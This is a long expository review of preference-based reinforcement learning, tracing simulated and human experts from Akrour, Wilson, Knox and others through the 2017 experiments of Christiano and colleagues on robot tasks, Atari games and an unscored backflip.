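| Akrour and colleagues (2011), robot in a maze | The run that reached the goal sooner or came closer to it, with a tie if the gap was under 50 time steps or 50 units of distance | A ranking of each new policy against earlier ones | Time left on reaching the goal or, for failures, how close the robot came |
| Akrour and colleagues (2011), two robots | The policy under which the robots explored more floor tiles while close to each other | A ranking of each new policy against earlier ones | The number of tiles |
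| Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), pendulum and mountain car | The action with the significantly higher average return when the simulator tried both | Preferences between actions in the same situation | Share of learned policies that balanced the pole for over 1,000 steps or reached the summit in under 75 |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), cancer | The treatment the patient survived; if both, the one at least as good on final tumor size and on peak toxicity | Preferences between doses, with none where the two measures conflicted | Tumor size, toxicity and risk of death in 200 new simulated patients |
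| Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), four tasks | The run with the larger total of hidden rewards, or fewer steps on the acrobot | One preference per round, two in the first | The hidden reward |

In the 2011 experiments, the robots' infrared sensors reached six centimeters, while the program measured distances across the whole arena, so a robot could not have computed the tile count itself. This wider view made the program a fair substitute for a person watching from above. The program also preserved the original problem, since it evaluated what the two robots achieved together and gave no reward for any single movement. But it could do this only in a simulator, which the method was meant to avoid. Akrour and colleagues again gave reproducibility as the reason for this setup.

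The robot in the maze reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average. It needed 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly instead of learning a model of them. With two robots, the learned model reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about nine-tenths. In a small grid world, however, a method that ignored the expert and tried new behaviors found the best policy after about 20 policies, while the method that learned from the expert needed about 30. Results from tasks this small are weak evidence of how useful preferences are.

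Another reason Fürnkranz and colleagues used coded rewards in their first study was to compare their method with an existing one that requires numbers. The older method learns from a situation only if one action is clearly the best, whereas theirs can use any clear preference between two actions. On the pendulum with nine actions, the older method could use 27% of the situations and theirs 78%. A person couldn't easily have supplied these preferences, because each summarized up to 200 simulated attempts per action.

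Their cancer experiment has no single reward, even inside the program. APRIL's expert would call a tie between the patient with a tumor of 1.30 and a toxicity of 0.13 and the one with 0.94 and 0.49, while the expert in this experiment would decline to compare them. The difference matters because a learner treats a tie as evidence that the outcomes are equally good. Both rules are reasonable ways to code a doctor's opinion, but neither experiment could show which one doctors would endorse. Fürnkranz and colleagues reported that their learned policy led to fewer deaths than random dosing or any constant dose.

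In Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's acrobot experiments, the simulated expert compared runs by their reward. Random policies seldom reach the goal within 500 steps, and the expert could not rank two failed runs, although a person could have said which swung higher. The researchers therefore made sure that every experiment produced a preference within its first three rounds. After 15 rounds, the new method's median return was −211, compared with −385 for an earlier method.

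They also decided against tuning the number of comparisons per round for each task, because this would add to a real expert's workload. But they tuned three other settings by hand on the same preference tasks. Every trial of a setting uses comparisons, and the reported totals leave those out. The comparisons cost nothing when a program makes them, but a team working with people would have to pay for them.

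### How common simulated experts were

The survey by Wirth and colleagues (2017) describes three applications that used human judgments: a robot that hands over a bottle, path planning for a robot arm, and a chess program trained on annotated games. They wrote that "nearly all other approaches" used toy problems and derived their preferences from the numerical returns of the runs.

That is generally right but a little too sweeping. Wilson's target policies and the expert in the cancer experiment of Fürnkranz and colleagues were coded, but neither compared numerical returns. Besides the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, the survey's table of test domains has 15 entries, at least five of which did not rely on a coded score. Three are the applications just mentioned. Another used people's numerical ratings of dialogues, and the fifth assumed that moves observed in games of Othello were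 better than the alternatives. Simulated experts were the norm for testing new algorithms, but researchers with a particular application in mind more often turned to human data.

According to the survey, typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find the best policy on the toy problems. As with APRIL, a single trial would therefore have taken little of a person's time. Repeating trials, comparing algorithms and tuning them would have taken much more. *SENIOR* (2025) still gives quick evaluation as its reason for using a coded expert.

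Coded experts made studies easier to repeat, but the results were still hard to compare. In 2012, studies used three different experts for the mountain car task alone. One judged behavior by progress toward the summit, another by resemblance to a target policy, and the third by average returns from repeated attempts. APRIL's 15 comparisons and Wilson's 50 queries therefore don't measure the same thing. Wirth and colleagues complained that the field had no common evaluation framework, and that researchers changed the noise, the features or the conditions for ending a run even when they used the same task.

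### What a program's answers can establish

The learner receives only answers and can't tell where they came from, so results with a simulated expert should carry over to a human one if the program's answers resemble a person's closely enough. A simulated expert also lets the experimenter measure how well the learning worked. As Christiano and colleagues later stated formally, an agent that learns from preferences generated by a known reward function should earn a high total reward under that function. Wilson's target policies also provide a way to measure learning.

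Simulated experts are well suited to measuring how efficiently an algorithm uses queries, because two algorithms can be tested with the same expert hundreds of times. A difference between 39 demonstrations and 140 is then unlikely to be due to a judge's mood. The size of the advantage may still depend on the expert. When two clips looked almost alike, Wilson's program gave a nearly random answer, which made random queries wasteful. A person might have answered "can't tell", which would have avoided a misleading label, or noticed a difference that the distance formula didn't capture.

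A known rule also allows proofs that a method converges on the right behavior. Akrour and colleagues gave one for a problem with $N$ positions in a row, where a policy says "left" or "right" at each position and the expert prefers whichever policy gets farther right. The learner creates new policies by flipping each instruction with probability $1/N$. To get exactly one position farther, it must flip one particular instruction and leave the earlier ones alone. The probability of this is at least

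$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{N-1} > \frac{1}{eN},$$

or about 1 in 27 for ten positions. They then showed that the learner selects the improved policy once it appears, provided that it doesn't give too much weight to novelty. The learner therefore keeps moving right. The proof needs an expert who always prefers the policy that gets farther and never makes a mistake.

Experimenters can make a simulated expert err, but only in ways they think of. Wilson's program often erred when clips were similar but rarely when they were very different, giving the wrong answer about once in 700 comparisons when the distances differed by 3. The 2017 team assumed that people sometimes answer at random however obvious the choice is, so the error rate is at least 5%. An algorithm that handles one pattern of errors may not handle the other. The noise in APRIL's cancer problem affected the patient's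 condition, not the expert's answers. Akrour and colleagues expected real preferences to be noisy but left the effect of wrong rankings to later work, as did Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann.

Simulated experts can't show whether people judge in the way the learner assumes. In Wilson's experiments, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the expert's answers came from the same Bayesian model that the learner used to interpret them, so the learner's model of the expert was correct by construction. The other experiments were somewhat harder tests, but they still only tested the learner against a different formula. In APRIL, for instance, the learner assumed that the expert used a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in different states, while the simulated expert in mountain car judged by the time taken to reach the summit.

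Researchers need people's answers to find out how people judge behavior. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* used both synthetic and human preferences to compare two models of preference, regret and partial return. The synthetic preferences could show how well each model supports learning when its assumptions hold, but only the human ones could show which model describes people better. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, which a program that picks the higher total would never do. They apparently did so because the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it may have been rare.

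A simulated expert cannot show that a method works where nobody can code the criterion, because writing the expert requires coding one. This holds even for experts without a reward function. Wilson's program needed a finished solution to the task, and the cancer program of Fürnkranz and colleagues needed a rule for ranking treatments. The learning problem is realistic in that the learner doesn't know the rule, but the experimenter still has to choose a task for which a rule exists. That excludes the kind of task Akrour and colleagues had in mind when they turned to preferences. Their APRIL paper ends with a plan to try the method on large-scale robotic problems, where good reward functions are "notoriously difficult" to design.

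## Experiments before 2017 with people and no coded reward

People taught machines behaviors without a coded reward several years before 2017. In the clearest case, from 2013, a researcher trained a robot called Nexi to perform five behaviors, using one button for approval and another for disapproval. Other early studies with human judges are weaker examples. In some, people made the comparisons, but a program could have checked the result. In others, people judged pictures or animations, so no agent was choosing actions.

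### Pictures and smoke that look right

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) considers an artist who wants a computer-generated surface to look a certain way. The artist can see at once whether a picture is right, but has to produce it by moving sliders whose effects interact. Nobody has a formula for "looks right", so the researchers had people choose between two pictures.

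They assumed that each picture $x$ has a hidden value $f(x)$, which the person perceives with some random error. The probability of choosing one picture over another then depends on the difference in value, just as the answers of Wilson's simulated expert depended on the difference in distance. They estimated $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a value and a margin of error for every slider setting, including settings nobody has seen. The program then showed the picture with the largest expected improvement on the best one so far. The estimate of $f$ only had to be accurate near its maximum.

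Five people tested the method in 150 trials, making about 2,240 choices in total. In each trial the person saw a target picture, one of 38 materials, and clicked whichever of two pictures looked more like it until the target turned up. Finding the target took 8.6 clicks on average when the program chose pictures by expected improvement, 17.9 when it chose the pictures with the most uncertain estimates, and 18.4 when it spread its choices at random over the possible settings. The subjects judged resemblance without a formula, but the computer stored the target and could detect when they had found it. Brochu and colleagues conceded that searching for a known picture would be an unrealistic test of the tool as a product.

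Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) came closer to real use in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, which tested a program that animates smoke and has 12 adjustable settings. In most sessions users again looked for a known target, which let the researchers compare forms of feedback. Users who rated one animation at a time needed 28 ratings on average, while users who picked the better of two needed about 8 choices and watched half as many animations. Comparisons therefore saved time, but the final errors were similar, at 0.31 for ratings and 0.36 for pairs, with a wide spread in both groups.

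The last 30 sessions had no target. Users imagined an animation, searched until they were satisfied, and rated from 1 to 10 how close the result was to what they had in mind. The average rating was 6.6 in the first 15 of these sessions. For the other 15, the program had learned from the earlier sessions which settings people tend to like, and the average rose to 7.4. With so few sessions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The average number of rounds fell from 11.3 to 6.5, which is harder to attribute to chance, although practice may have helped in the later sessions.

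In the smoke experiment, seven years before the backflip, people both supplied the feedback and judged the outcome, with no coded criterion in either role. However, the smoke doesn't respond to observations. The program had to find 12 good numbers, whereas a policy has to choose an action in every situation the agent meets.

### Robots that people judged and a program could score

Akrour's group moved from simulated experts to human ones in 2013. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag taught a small e-puck robot to drive up to another robot whose lights were on, a simplified version of docking in a swarm. They reduced the camera image to 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions, plus one for nothing in sight. The robot had five possible moves in each state, which allows $5^{16}$, or about 153 billion, policies.

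The robot demonstrated a policy for 80 time steps. The expert then activated its front sensors if the run was better than the best one so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and put the robot back at the start. In all five repetitions, the learned policy reached the target after five comparisons. The experts were the researchers, and they made mistakes. In one repetition, the expert's third comparison favored a run in which the robot had spent much less time at the target, and the robot began to assign a high value to having nothing in sight. It recovered after the next comparison.

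Working with people also led to changes in the algorithm. APRIL had treated every answer as correct, an assumption that did not hold on a real robot. Sometimes both runs were equally bad and neither answer fitted, so Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *On-board Robot Interactive Training* adds a third answer, given through the side sensors. These problems had not come up with a simulated expert that followed a fixed rule. Although a person judged the e-puck's runs, the researchers still measured success with a "true reward" based on visits to the goal state, which a computer could identify from the camera image.

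Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, used the same model of human error. Let $z$ be the true difference in value between two runs. The model assumes that the expert never errs if the difference is larger than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily to one half as the difference shrinks to zero. The computer doesn't know the threshold, so it averages over all thresholds from 0 to a maximum $M$, which gives

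$$P(\text{first run preferred}) = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right) \quad \text{for } 0<|z|<M.$$

The expert prefers the first run 67% of the time if it is better by a tenth of $M$, 92% of the time if it is better by half of $M$, and always if it is better by more than $M$.

They then emulated users of different competence on three simulated tasks. In a grid world with 25 cells, the learner reached the target behavior after about 30 comparisons. The emulated user made more mistakes when the learner's estimate of the user's competence was too low. The user's rule for answering had not changed, so the difference came from the questions. With too low an estimate, the learner improved more slowly and kept showing poor runs that were hard to tell apart. This result rests on the assumption that errors depend on how close the runs are in value.

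On the cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the emulated user preferred whichever run lasted longer. Learning this task took two comparisons, compared with about 15 for Wilson's method. Learning to balance a bicycle, with a neural network of 210 weights as the policy, took 15 comparisons, compared with about 20 for Wilson's method. The results are averages over 48 repetitions for the cart-pole and 21 for the other two tasks.

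In the fourth task, a real Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, had to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. It had three actions, and every demonstration lasted ten steps. Over five repetitions, the robot needed an average of 10 comparisons when the researchers described its posture with 13 states, and 24 when they used 20 states.

A person probably gave the Nao this feedback, though the paper doesn't say who. It says that a program emulated the user in the grid world and on the cart-pole, but doesn't say so for the Nao. It also gives settings for the emulated user's errors with the results for the three simulated tasks, but not with the Nao's. On their poster for *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues put the trial under the heading "Training in-situ" and wrote that "all experts (and us) made mistakes". If people answered every query, reaching the target in all ten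 repetitions took about 170 judgments.

Even so, the Nao experiment is weak evidence of teaching without a coded reward. Akrour and colleagues plotted the robot's progress as "true utility", and the target pose was one of the states used to describe its posture, so a reward of 1 for that state would have specified the task. They hoped to have the Nao grasp a soft plastic glass next, a harder task because the robot had no touch sensors and a person watching would have to make up for that.

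### Five behaviors taught with two buttons

In 2013, Knox, Stone and Breazeal reported an experiment in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* with Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. A motion-capture system gave it the distance and direction to a movable object. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button worth +1 and another worth −1.

The robot learned with TAMER, a method that fits a model of the trainer's approval to their button presses. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER attributes each press to what the robot was doing 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted approval and doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the action's consequences. TAMER's model is a reward model in a weaker sense than the one from 2017, where the agent was trained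 to maximize total predicted reward over time.

| Behavior | What Nexi had to do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front of it | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the opposite direction | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
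| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |

Only the way the trainer pressed the buttons and moved the object changed from one behavior to the next. Knox and colleagues used no coded reward and no performance measure. The trainer, who was the first author, decided when a behavior was right, and the researchers published videos and maps of the learned approval. Earlier experiments with TAMER had measured how well people could train an agent to maximize a predetermined score. One line of research had therefore already moved from scored tasks to unscored behaviors, a step that the "new test" reading attributes to 2017.

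These behaviors were easy to code, which weakens them as examples of tasks with no programmatic objective. The paper includes diagrams showing the right action for each position of the object, and a programmer could turn them into a few lines of control code. The backflip has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a reward for it took two hours to write. A more serious weakness is that one person invented, taught and judged the behaviors, so the evaluation can't show whether an outsider would have recognized a toy tantrum or could have taught one.

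Most of the failed sessions failed because the trainer and the robot perceived different things. When the object left the cameras' range, Nexi kept acting on its last known position while the trainer responded to its actual position. After the researchers added an alarm, training succeeded for the four remaining behaviors in consecutive sessions. A simulated expert that reads the same data as the learner would not have exposed this problem.

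### Corrections, ratings and a comfortable handover

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) let people help the robot find better behavior, which buttons and comparisons leave to the robot. Their Baxter robot moved groceries at a checkout, where a good path depends on the item. A knife should stay away from people, and a heavy item should not pass over a fragile one. The user could click the first of the robot's candidate paths that was better than the one it ranked highest, or take hold of the arm and move it to a better position.

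The robot scores a path $y$ as $w\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of measurements and $w$ a list of weights. If the user replaces $y$ with $\bar y$, the weights change by a simple rule:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y).$$

The learner treats the correction as a preference for the new path $\bar y$ over the original path $y$. If the new path keeps the knife farther from a vase, for example, the learner gives more weight to distance from fragile objects. Moving the arm takes more effort than picking a clip, but it shows the robot a path it may not have tried. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, extended the work to a second robot, the PR2, and offered three ways of giving feedback.

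The original study covered 16 checkout tasks. According to Wirth and colleagues, the whole project grew to 35 tasks, and an expert scored 2,100 paths from 1 to 5 for use in evaluation. After 20 rounds of feedback, the robot's choice of the best path scored between 0.78 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match with the expert's ranking. People thus replaced the hidden reward in evaluation as well as in teaching. Human scores like these can test many algorithms without new judgments, as long as the algorithms rank only the paths already scored.

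In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues chose ratings over comparisons to teach a robot to grasp. They argued that grasping has no reliable measure of success, and that the measures experts have written lead to worse grasps than a person guiding the robot's arm. They argued against comparisons because each answer provides only one bit. They cited an estimate, from a review of psychological experiments, that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a single quality, enough to tell roughly 3 to 15 levels apart. The smoke animations are a counterexample, because users who rated them needed more judgments than users who compared them. Wirth and colleagues also doubted that people can convey the extra information reliably.

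The method has much in common with the 2017 loop. The robot improves its policy using a learned reward model, which scores most runs without the expert. The expert rates a promising run only if the model's uncertainty is large compared with the noise in the expert's ratings. Daniel and colleagues then used a reward learned for grasping a box to teach the robot to grasp a pestle. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) again learned a policy and a reward together from ratings.

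Both papers also warn that hand-written rewards often lead to "undesired emergent behavior". Some roboticists were therefore already worried by 2014, two years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that an agent might follow its reward and still misbehave. Daniel and colleagues treated this as a practical nuisance in robot learning and did not connect it with the safety of more capable systems.

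The closest precedent that used comparisons of physical behavior is a 2015 experiment by Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, which Wirth and colleagues describe in their survey. A robot arm with a three-fingered hand passed a bottle to a person, who might be sitting, walking or running. To make the handover as comfortable as possible, the robot had to adjust both its path and the stiffness of its arm. People compared handovers and could add ratings from 1 to 10. Averaged over five trials, performance rose steadily and leveled off after about 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues note that the number of preferences and the distance from the best possible policy remain unclear, so it is hard to judge how efficient the method was. Still, people used comparisons to teach a real robot a quality that is hard to code, two years before Christiano and colleagues did so in simulation.

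In 2012, Sugiyama and colleagues turned people's numerical ratings of dialogues into preferences and trained a learner on them. According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, this gave better results than standard reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning. The learner used existing data and did not produce new dialogues for people to judge, so they could not correct its mistakes as they appeared.

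### How much the researchers supplied by hand

Before 2017, people had taught behaviors without a coded reward by pressing buttons and by giving corrections, ratings and comparisons. The tasks stayed small, partly because researchers had to decide in advance what information the learner would use and which actions it could take.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the learner had to find |
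|---|---|---|
| Brochu and colleagues, smoke | An animation program | 12 settings |
| Akrour and colleagues, e-puck | 16 states and a table of how moves change them | One of five moves for each state |
| Akrour and colleagues, Nao | 13 or 20 states | One of three moves for each state |
| Knox and colleagues, Nexi | Distance and direction of the object | One of four moves for each position |
| Jain and colleagues, Baxter | Labels such as "sharp" or "liquid" for every object, and 75 other measurements of each path | Weights for ranking paths |
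| Daniel and colleagues, grasping | The features of a grasp that matter for its reward | Settings for a movement and a reward for its outcome |

Some of these robots had many joints, but the learning problems were still small. A planning program generated Baxter's paths, and the learner only ranked them. The arm in the handover experiment had seven degrees of freedom, but the method needed a policy with few parameters. Wirth and colleagues thought the method was most likely unsuitable for larger policies, because Gaussian processes would then need many samples and a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues pointed to this difference in size when they compared their robots and Atari games with earlier work.

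The early agents also practiced very little. Nexi's active training took about 55 minutes for all five behaviors, enough for at most 2,200 moves. The e-puck's expert judged every new run, which was possible because the robot planned with a table of expected effects and needed only a handful of runs. Deep reinforcement learning needs too much experience for a person to judge every run. Daniel's reward model already scored runs that the expert never rated, but it depended on a short list of hand-chosen features.

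Removing those features increased the number of human judgments each task required. Wirth and colleagues noted that earlier methods had usually needed a few dozen preferences at most on toy problems, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed at least several hundred in 2017. Even then, people judged only a tiny share of the agent's experience.

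## The 2017 experiments: scored tasks and unscored behaviors

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 15 tasks that had a coded reward and on three behaviors that had none. On the scored tasks, they hid the reward from the agent and used it to measure results. For the unscored behaviors, they described what the agents did and published videos. The two groups of experiments also differed in who judged the clips and how often the team repeated a run.

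| | Robot tasks | Atari games | Unscored behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Human comparisons for each | 700 | 5,500 | 800 to about 1,300 |
| Who compared the clips | Contractors on six tasks, an author on two | Contractors | The authors |
| Runs with human judges | One per task | One per game | Not reported |
| Runs with a simulated expert | Five per setting | Three per setting | None |
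| Measure of success | Hidden reward | Hidden reward | Videos |

### Additions to the training loop

Christiano and colleagues had to adapt the methods of Akrour's group and of Wilson and colleagues to neural networks, which can fit a few hundred human comparisons in many different ways. They also had to handle agents that train for so long that their later behavior looks nothing like their early behavior.

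Akrour's experts had judged whole runs, while the 2017 clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. The team estimated that it collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times as much human time. It chose the clip length based on how long judges took. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening the clips further saved little. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. Longer clips made each comparison more informative but gave less information per frame.

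The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations. Wilson and colleagues had assumed they could start both clips from the same state, which makes an answer easier to interpret. In 2017 the contractors were instructed to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left.

The reward model averaged the outputs of three neural networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The team held back $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons to check for overfitting. A network that predicts its training comparisons much better than the held-back ones has memorized answers instead of learning what people prefer. To limit this, the training procedure adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

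The same three networks helped to select questions. The program drew ten candidate pairs for each one it would show, had every network predict the winner, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the networks give the first clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning. The variance is

$$\frac{(0.9-0.5)^2+(0.5-0.5)^2+(0.1-0.5)^2}{3} = 0.107,$$

which makes the pair a good candidate. If all three networks give the first clip a 0.5 chance, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. The outcome is uncertain in both cases, but in the second the networks agree that the clips are about equally good, so an answer would probably teach them little.

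Judges kept answering throughout training, but less and less often. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from clips of an untrained agent. After $T$ frames of practice, the rate of new comparisons was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6},$$

so it fell to half after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. Early answers keep a poor reward model from sending the agent in the wrong direction, and later ones cover situations that the untrained agent never reached. For the games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that recent behavior had enough weight.

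### Keeping the environment from revealing the goal

An agent can learn about its goal from how an episode ends, even when the reward is hidden. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives every step the same reward $c$. An episode of $L$ steps then earns $cL$, so the agent earns more from longer episodes if $c$ is positive and from shorter ones if $c$ is negative.

A constant reward is enough to solve some standard tasks. A cart-pole episode ends when the pole falls, so a positive constant teaches the agent to balance the pole. A mountain car episode ends at the summit, so a negative constant teaches the agent to drive up the hill. The developers of imitation, a software library for reward learning, point out that an algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, a constant reward gives every policy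 the same total, so the agent learns nothing from it.

An algorithm's learned rewards may also have the right sign by accident. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to detect this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step adds a point in one version and subtracts a point in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes does well when steps subtract points and badly when they add them.

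Atari games have the same problem. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks and loses a life when the ball gets past. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) noted that a reward of +1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough for a high score.

Christiano and colleagues prevented the agent from using the ends of episodes as information about the task. On the robot tasks, they replaced the rule that ended an episode when, for example, the robot fell over with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from comparisons. The games still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that a life or an episode had ended. The team also blacked out the scores and hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

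The team also removed the penalty on large torques, the turning forces in the joints, from the hidden reward used in the standard robot tasks. Judges can't see torque in a clip, so their comparisons could not have conveyed this penalty. Removing it made the test fairer to the judges, but the test then didn't cover what happens when they can't see something important.

Even after such precautions, a rising game score doesn't prove that the agent learned the goal from its judges. Burda and colleagues trained agents without a game score or end-of-episode signal, rewarding them only for reaching situations whose outcomes they predicted badly. With one version of this curiosity reward, agents scored higher than a random player in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks creates new patterns that are hard to predict, so an agent with this reward collects points as a by-product.

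The 2017 agents had no curiosity reward, and the team could check whether their scores depended on the comparisons. With a simulated expert making the comparisons, the Breakout agents scored about 20, or 50 when it made enough of them. An agent that got its goal from the game's design alone would not have improved with more comparisons.

### The robot tasks

The eight robot tasks ran in a physics simulator. In five of them, a simulated body such as the one-legged Hopper or the four-legged Ant had to travel to the right. The other three involved holding up one or two pendulums, or moving the tip of an arm to a target. For each task, the team trained agents on 700 human comparisons, on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones, and on the true reward.

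On all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 simulated comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Human comparisons were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the simulated ones, which had no errors.

These human results come from single runs, and deep reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) described spending about eight months reproducing the 2017 system. On one test task, moving a dot to the center of a square, settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three reruns.

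The result for any one robot task is therefore weak evidence, but the results together are stronger. An author supplied the comparisons for two tasks because time was short, and contractors supplied them for the other six. If each of those six runs had only a one-in-three chance of success, all six would succeed about once in 729 attempts, so the method is unlikely to have worked with people only by luck.

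However, the contractors were mostly applying a rule. For Hopper, their instructions were to judge the clips first by movement to the right and to break near-ties by the robot's height. For the arm, they had to prefer the clip in which the tip stayed closer to the target. These instructions were the coded goals put into words, with small changes. The robot experiments show that people can convey a given rule through a few hundred answers, but they don't show that people can convey a preference nobody has written down.

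Human comparisons led to significantly better results on the Ant task than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told contractors to look first for a robot standing upright and only then for speed. The coded reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. The useful rule came from the written instructions, not from something the contractors noticed on their own, so a programmer could have given the same rule to a simulated expert.

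### The Atari games

Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it. They then made 5,500 comparisons, which covered about 275,000 time steps, or roughly half a percent of the agent's 50 million.

The method worked less well on the games. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or come close to the performance of training on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached it, although they improved substantially and often passed the first level of Space Invaders.

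Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. They often matched the results of about 40% fewer simulated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggested that human comparisons fell short because people made mistakes and contractors judging the same run were inconsistent with each other. Contractors also worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate their answers on a narrow part of the game. The simulated comparisons avoided these problems because they came from a program that answered immediately and always applied the same rule.

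The agent that learned from people failed most clearly on Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colors. It never beat the first level. The team thought short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. A simulated expert avoids this difficulty because it adds up points instead of interpreting the picture. Since the same loop eventually worked with simulated answers, the human answers were probably the problem, although a single run can also fail by chance. Without a game score, the team would have found it much harder to tell whether the judgments or the algorithm were at fault.

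On Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the simulated expert's comparisons or on the true reward. The player earns points by passing other cars, which rarely happens while an agent is still driving at random. If neither clip contains a pass, the simulated expert rates them equal. The contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing, such as gaining on the car ahead, so the agent had something to learn from before its first pass. This is better evidence than Ant that people can add information, since the instructions mentioned only passing and getting passed. But the advantage was over agents trained with A3C, a learning algorithm that explores poorly in this game. The results from human comparisons were comparable to those of DQN, another algorithm, trained on the true reward.

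The two companies' announcements described some of these results more dramatically than the paper did. Leike and colleagues called the Enduro performance superhuman and wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper, however, reports substantial improvement on Breakout with simulated comparisons.

### Better than the true reward

The robots did slightly better when trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons than when trained on the true reward. This is strange because the simulated expert's answers come entirely from the true reward, so they can't contain more information about the goal than the reward itself. A conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues called the result highly unexpected and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

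Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave positive values to behavior that usually comes before high reward. Suppose a movement takes five steps and the coded reward gives 1 at the last step. A reward model that gives 0.2 at every step assigns the same total to any clip containing the whole movement. Clips containing only part of the movement could distinguish the two rewards, but a model fitted to limited data may still spread the reward across the steps. The agent then gets some reward for starting the movement, which makes the rest easier to discover.

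The reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added two less interesting possibilities: a change in the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus they had used to encourage exploration. They did not test which explanation was right.

Another reviewer suspected that people judge by something like value, the future reward they expect from a situation, and not strictly by the reward already earned. That would fit the contractors' behavior on Enduro. The same reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The paper's results don't answer this, because they measure the agents' behavior, which is the more important test.

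### What happened without the additions

The hidden rewards also let the team remove one part of the method at a time and measure the effect on performance. These tests used simulated comparisons. Testing one change on one Atari game took three runs of about 5,500 comparisons each, which would have taken a person about 18 hours at four seconds per answer.

On the robot tasks, the team would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames instead of clips. Choosing questions by disagreement sometimes hurt performance. Comparisons worked clearly better than exact scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign.

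Collecting all the comparisons at the start led to the endless volleys in Pong. A player gains a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. An untrained agent misses nearly every ball, so early clips probably contain many lost points and few won ones. A reward model fitted to them can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. The best policy under such a reward is to keep the ball in play forever. The problem shows up in the game's score, because an endless volley earns no points, but the reward model's output could stay high throughout.

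### Three behaviors without a score

The team first taught Hopper an unscored behavior, the backflip. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the judge saw at most 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of that experience. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

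OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that increases with its height, among other things. A backflip reward can therefore be programmed, although the experiment trained the robot without one.

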